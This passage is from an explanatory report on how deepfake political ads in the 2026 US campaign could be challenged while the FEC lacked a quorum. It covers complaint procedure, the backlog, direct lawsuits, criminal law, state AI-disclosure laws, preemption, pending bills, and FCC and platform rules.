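1. **Filing.** Someone who believes that the ad violated FECA sends the FEC a signed and sworn complaint.
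2. **Response.** The FEC notifies Collins's campaign within five days. The campaign then has at least 15 days to explain why the commission should take no action.
3. **Recommendation.** The general counsel's office studies both sides and advises the commissioners whether there is "reason to believe" that a violation occurred.
4. **Reason to believe.** Four commissioners must agree before an investigation can begin.
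5. **Investigation.** Staff collect documents and testimony. The general counsel then recommends whether to find "probable cause", a stronger finding that also takes four votes.
6. **Settlement.** The FEC must normally spend at least 30 days trying to reach an agreement, which may include a fine. Four commissioners must approve it.
7. **Lawsuit.** If the talks fail, four commissioners can vote to sue. The FEC cannot fine an unwilling campaign for a violation of this kind, so it has to ask a federal court to do so.

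From May 2025 a complaint could complete the first three steps, but the commissioners could not vote on it, which delayed weak cases as well as strong ones. If the NRSC had a good answer to a complaint about the Talarico video, nobody could formally clear the committee.

Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, filed a complaint with the FEC on 13 August 2025. The commission had not acted on it by February 2026, and the group sued the agency, describing the wait in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

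A complaint about the Schumer video might have had to wait even for staff to handle it, because the FEC closed in October 2025. Public Citizen blames the closure on the missing quorum and claims it lasted into 2026. The government shutdown is a more likely cause, since staff handled complaints without a quorum both before and after the shutdown.

No complaint to the FEC about AI content in the 2026 campaign is publicly known, and the coverage of the four ads mentions none. But the FEC does not publish pending complaints, as NOTUS points out, so someone may have filed one without announcing it.

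Some people took their objections elsewhere. A Wisconsin resident complained to a state ethics panel about an AI image in a congressman's ad, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026). In Michigan, a candidate's supporter accused a PAC of omitting a required AI disclosure, according to News From The States' *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026). That complaint probably relied on state law too, because FECA requires no such disclosure. Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026) found that by October, candidates were turning to lawyers over AI attack ads.

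In July 2026 Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sent the FEC a request about AI, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). The two remaining commissioners could not have issued a rule in response.

### The backlog and the five-year limit

Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026) summarises figures that CBS News compiled from agency records. In the 12 months before the FEC lost its quorum, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties. After losing its quorum, it resolved no cases and imposed no new penalties through October 2026. The number of open cases rose from 154 to 307 within a year.

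Penalties were small even before the FEC lost its quorum. A million dollars over 180 cases averages less than $6,000 each, and many cases end without any fine. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that fines had declined every year since fiscal year 2022, when they totaled about $3.6 million. They then fell to zero because the commission had no quorum.

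At 180 cases a year, the FEC would need about 20 months to clear its backlog of 307 cases, even if no new ones arrived. The backlog grew by 153 cases in a year when the commission closed none, so it received roughly 153 new ones. If intake stayed at that level, the backlog would shrink by only 27 cases a year and take more than 11 years to clear. The commission could go faster by dismissing cases in bulk. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that dozens of complaints are likely to end that way.

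A long delay can also rule out a civil penalty, because the government generally has five years from a violation to seek one in court, and that period keeps running while the FEC lacks a quorum. Some of the stalled investigations began in 2022 and 2023, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026), and the conduct under investigation is older. Greenwood reported that by December 2026 about 100 open cases, roughly a third of the total, were nearing the limit.

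The time limit for Collins's November 2025 deepfake of Ossoff expires in November 2030, and the limits for the two Talarico deepfakes expire in March and June 2031. If the FEC resumed work in January 2027, closed 180 cases a year and took the oldest first, it would finish the present backlog around September 2028. That would leave about two years for a complaint about the Ossoff video, which could be enough because the ad is public, its maker is known and the dispute is mainly about law. But even the tiny case against David Garrett's committee took more than four years.

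Lawyers disagree about whether the delay encouraged campaigns to break the law. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who runs the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that there was "blanket impunity for lawbreaking" and that campaigns were pushing boundaries more as a result. Brad Smith, a former Republican chair of the FEC, told NOTUS that "no decent attorney" would advise a client to break the law because the quorum was missing. Campaigns did remain liable for what they did during the gap, but the maker of a deepfake ad faced at most a fine years after the election, and only if four commissioners first agreed that the ad was illegal.

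## Who else could act against deepfake ads while the FEC could not?

FECA lets complainants go to court when the commission does not act. The Justice Department, the states, Congress, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and online platforms also had powers that did not depend on four FEC votes. State law offered the best chance of a remedy before an election, but it was unclear how far it applied to federal races.

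### Suing the FEC, then the maker of the ad

Under 52 U.S.C. 30109(a)(8), a complainant harmed by the FEC's failure to act within 120 days may sue the commission in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may declare the failure "contrary to law" and give the FEC 30 days to comply. If the FEC does not comply, the complainant may sue the alleged violator. A court can then decide, without a vote by the commissioners, whether an ad broke the law.

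Senate Majority PAC brought two such suits on 5 February 2026, 176 days after complaining to the FEC. Neither is about AI. In the first, the PAC alleges that the NRSC spent at least $4.8 million on television ads in 2024 from accounts reserved for legal and headquarters costs. The second concerns discounts on television airtime that the broadcaster Sarkes Tarzian allegedly gave the NRSC and a Nevada Senate campaign.

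The FEC lacked the votes to defend itself. In its two-page response to the first suit, *Defendant Federal Election Commission's Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), the commission told the court only that it had no authority to argue the merits. The NRSC asked to join the case the next day and has argued for dismissal in the commission's place.

In *National Republican Senatorial Committee's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the NRSC argued that the FEC does not act "contrary to law" when it fails to take steps the law forbids without a quorum. It also argued that the PAC had suffered no injury that would entitle it to sue, and that judicial review of the FEC's enforcement choices violates Article II of the Constitution. In *SMP's Opposition to NRSC's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the PAC replied that it was not blaming the FEC for obeying the quorum rule. It argued that Congress created the direct suit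 for exactly this situation, and that the NRSC's reading would remove that option when complainants need it most.

Earlier rulings mostly favour the PAC. In October 2020, during an earlier loss of quorum, a court declared the FEC's inaction on a complaint unlawful, and four months later it allowed the complainant to sue the alleged violator. But according to the FEC's account, another judge refused a default judgment, a ruling against a party that does not defend itself, in March 2021 because the plaintiff had sued and requested it while the commission lacked a quorum. The plaintiff asked again after the quorum returned, and won.

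*Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided two months after the NRSC filed its motion, may have strengthened the NRSC's Article II argument. But the case was about who may remove commissioners, and the Court did not decide whether Congress may let injured parties sue one another.

The FEC's case page for the first of the two suits (2026) listed no decision as of late July, and its page for the second (2026) listed none as of early June.

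Other plaintiffs got a little further. In a *Minute Order* (2026) of 29 April, a judge of the same court partly granted a request for default against the FEC despite its quorum notice. A second judge found in a *Minute Order* (2026) of 7 June that the commission had failed to defend another case. Julie Seegers, who had complained about the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue, also sued, and in May a third judge asked whether to pause her case until the quorum returned. She objected, and the court clerk entered a default on 8 July, according to Seegers's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). She still needed a judgment, and a plaintiff suing a federal agency must produce evidence to get one.

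Seegers had filed her FEC complaint 313 days before that default. At the same pace, a complaint filed on 1 December 2025 about Mike Collins's deepfake of Jon Ossoff would have reached a default around 10 October 2026. The FEC would then have had 30 days to comply with any judgment, so a direct suit against Collins's campaign could not have begun before the election on 3 November.

Some direct suits take far longer. Giffords, a gun safety group, sued the FEC in 2019 over complaints about the National Rifle Association's campaign spending and won the right to sue NRA affiliates. The NRA later tried to overturn that judgment, and an appeals court did not reject the attempt until 4 September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026).

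The plaintiffs in the campaign finance cases also argued that the FEC's inaction had injured them by depriving them of information about money that FECA requires campaigns to disclose. Section 30124 contains no such disclosure duty, so an advocacy group or an ordinary voter might struggle to show a comparable injury from a deepfake. Ossoff would have a better claim, since the video showed him saying things he had not said. A direct suit would at least let a judge decide whether an openly attributed deepfake counts as speaking "for" an opponent, a question the FEC had left open.

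Complainants may find it harder to sue directly if the FEC regains its quorum. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a failed vote on "reason to believe" counted as action on a complaint. A restored commission could therefore block a direct suit by holding a vote and deadlocking. The complainant could still challenge a dismissal, but courts generally do not review dismissals that the FEC bases on its discretion over which cases to pursue.

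### Criminal prosecution

The Justice Department can prosecute violations of section 30124 without a referral from the FEC. A FECA violation is usually a crime only if it involves more than a certain amount of money, but that threshold does not apply to fraudulent misrepresentation. Prosecutors must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully", which in campaign finance cases generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

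Prosecutors would struggle to meet that last requirement in a case about an ad like Collins's, because it is hard to prove that people knew they were breaking a law when the agency in charge had not decided whether it applied to them. They could more easily prosecute an anonymous video disguised as the opponent's own message, or a cloned voice asking for donations, which could also be wire fraud.

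Federal prosecutors have used a civil rights law, 18 U.S.C. 241, against false information about how to vote. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey over images from the 2016 campaign falsely claiming that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. None of the four ads discussed earlier misled people about how, when or where to vote.

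There is no known federal prosecution over a deepfake ad from the 2026 campaign. The best-known criminal case over a political deepfake was a state case in New Hampshire. Before the state's January 2024 primary, the consultant Steve Kramer arranged robocalls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. The state charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

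### State labels and bans

By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein. Most require labels, while some ban deceptive deepfakes. A few states instead give people rights over their own likeness.

| Type of law | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Requires a clear notice that the content is AI-generated; some states also require a tag in the file's metadata | New Mexico, Mississippi; with metadata tags, Colorado and Washington |
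| Ban | Forbids realistic impersonation intended to deceive voters | Maryland, Texas |
| Right to one's likeness | Lets people sue over unauthorised AI depictions of them; some states exempt campaigns | Montana, Virginia |

In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can ask a court to order the sponsor to take it down, which could help before an election. In Maryland, however, only the state can enforce the law. Penalties in other states range from small fines to prison.

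A ban can also apply only near an election. As enacted in 2019, the Texas law covers deepfake videos published within 30 days of an election. The NRSC's video of James Talarico appeared in March and the *Sound of Music* parody in June, months before the November election. Under that wording, neither original release violated the ban.

The First Amendment is a greater threat to these laws. Courts have overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, and Wiley Rein's guide attributes the rulings to the laws' failure to exempt satire. The California case began with Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad that imitated her voice. One of the state's laws allowed parody only if it was labeled, and Kohls said the required type was so large that the label would fill his screen. A federal judge held in 2025 that the law restricted speech based on its content and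 that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, such as answering false speech with more speech.

The rulings are close to what Cooksey predicted for a federal rule. But they do not invalidate every state's law, and a short label on realistic, deceptive content is easier to defend than a ban, or than a label on an obvious joke. Most states exempt satire and parody, so officials have to decide which ads qualify.

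In 2026, Oregon opened an investigation into Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican running for the US House, after a Democratic candidate in another district complained about his unlabelled AI videos. One showed Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek terrorising children in an apparent Satanic ritual. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) described 2026 as the first year the state's 2024 disclosure law had been tested.

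Lockwood could be fined up to $10,000 if a judge finds a violation, but he has a strong defence because Oregon's law covers depictions that a reasonable person would take for real, and it exempts satire. In the ritual video, Bynum has claws and Kotek's eyes glow red. The NRSC's realistic deepfake of Talarico would be a much better test of such a law.

In Michigan, the dispute was over whether an ad used AI. Michigan Values PAC spent $365,000 on cable ads attacking Bridget Brink, a Democrat running for the U.S. House in the state's 7th district. One showed Donald Trump holding a portfolio with her picture in it. In June, a Brink supporter complained to the Michigan Bureau of Elections that the PAC had used AI to alter footage of Trump without the disclosure state law requires. News From The States reported that two AI detection tools did not identify the video as AI-generated.

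Those results do not prove that the PAC avoided AI, because detection tools can miss it, particularly when it changes only part of a real video. But they show why label laws are hard to enforce during a short campaign. The state first has to establish how someone made the video, perhaps by demanding production files, and that takes time.

The PAC in the Michigan complaint could argue that state law did not apply, because it was registered with the FEC and the ad was about a federal candidate.

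### Can a state regulate ads in federal races?

Under 52 U.S.C. 30143, FECA and the FEC's rules override "any provision of State law with respect to election to Federal office". A literal reading would bar states from applying their deepfake laws to congressional races. The FEC's narrower regulation, 11 CFR 108.7, reserves for federal law the registration of political committees, the disclosure of their receipts and spending, and limits on contributions and spending. It leaves voting fraud and similar offences to the states, and neither list includes deepfakes.

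Campaigns have a better preemption argument against state label requirements than against state bans. FECA already requires certain notices in political ads, so a state that requires another notice is regulating the same subject. In a 2012 advisory opinion, the FEC concluded that, for calls solely about federal candidates, federal law overrode a New Hampshire requirement that callers identify who was behind certain election polls. A state could answer that an AI label is different because it discloses whether footage is authentic, not who paid for the ad.

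A state ban on deceptive impersonation is more likely than a labeling requirement to survive preemption because it is closer to fraud or defamation law, which states have traditionally controlled. However, it is also more vulnerable under the First Amendment.

A campaign or a state would normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion on whether a state's deepfake rules applied. The FEC could not issue one without a quorum, and a lawsuit was unlikely to help. In *McCutcheon v. FEC*, a case from an earlier loss of quorum, a federal court held that the quorum requirement took precedence over the FEC's duty to answer such requests on time. Campaigns had to follow each state's rules or risk a court case about whether they applied. Even an advisory opinion would not have permanently settled the question, since courts can disagree with the FEC.

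### The bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in July 2026 would change federal law in different ways. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced the AI Ads Act on 27 July. According to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Generated Campaign Ads* (2026), a press release from Schiff's office, it would:

- extend the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to AI-generated content;
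- apply the ban to everyone, not only to candidates and their agents;
- drop the requirement that the matter be damaging to the victim.

The second change matters most for the 2026 ads because it would remove the main defence available to party committees and outside groups. However, the bill may not resolve the dispute over openly attributed ads. Schiff said the bill targets ads that misrepresent candidates' positions, but the summary still refers to people "purporting to act on behalf of" candidates or committees.

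Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It would require political ads to carry a label stating whether generative AI had produced any of their images, audio or video, so nobody would need to prove deceit or harm. But the requirement would also cover harmless uses of AI, and viewers could miss the label unless the rules on its size and placement were strict.

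Morelle's bill went to the Committee on House Administration. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

In a letter about AI that month, Lawler and Gottheimer mainly warned the FEC that chatbots gave voters inaccurate or biased answers (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). They also sent the letter to the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, and asked the agencies to coordinate and to examine AI companies' safeguards. They did not ask for a rule on deepfake ads.

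### Broadcasters and online platforms

In July 2024, the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters, cable systems and satellite providers to ask political advertisers whether their ads used AI, and to say so on air if they did. The proposal would not have banned any ad or covered the internet. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who voted against it, became the FCC's chair in January 2025. The proposal had not become a binding rule by June 2026, when Wiley Rein's guide stated that federal law did not yet regulate deepfake political ads. The FCC has power over robocalls, and in 2024 it fined Kramer $6 million over the fake Biden calls. Television stations can refuse a deepfake from an outside group, but federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own ad.

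Facebook, Instagram and YouTube require some disclosure of AI in political ads. The platforms can reject an ad or suspend an advertiser within hours, much faster than a court can rule. But they rely heavily on advertisers to declare their use of AI, and rules for paid ads do not necessarily apply to a video that a campaign posts on its own account.
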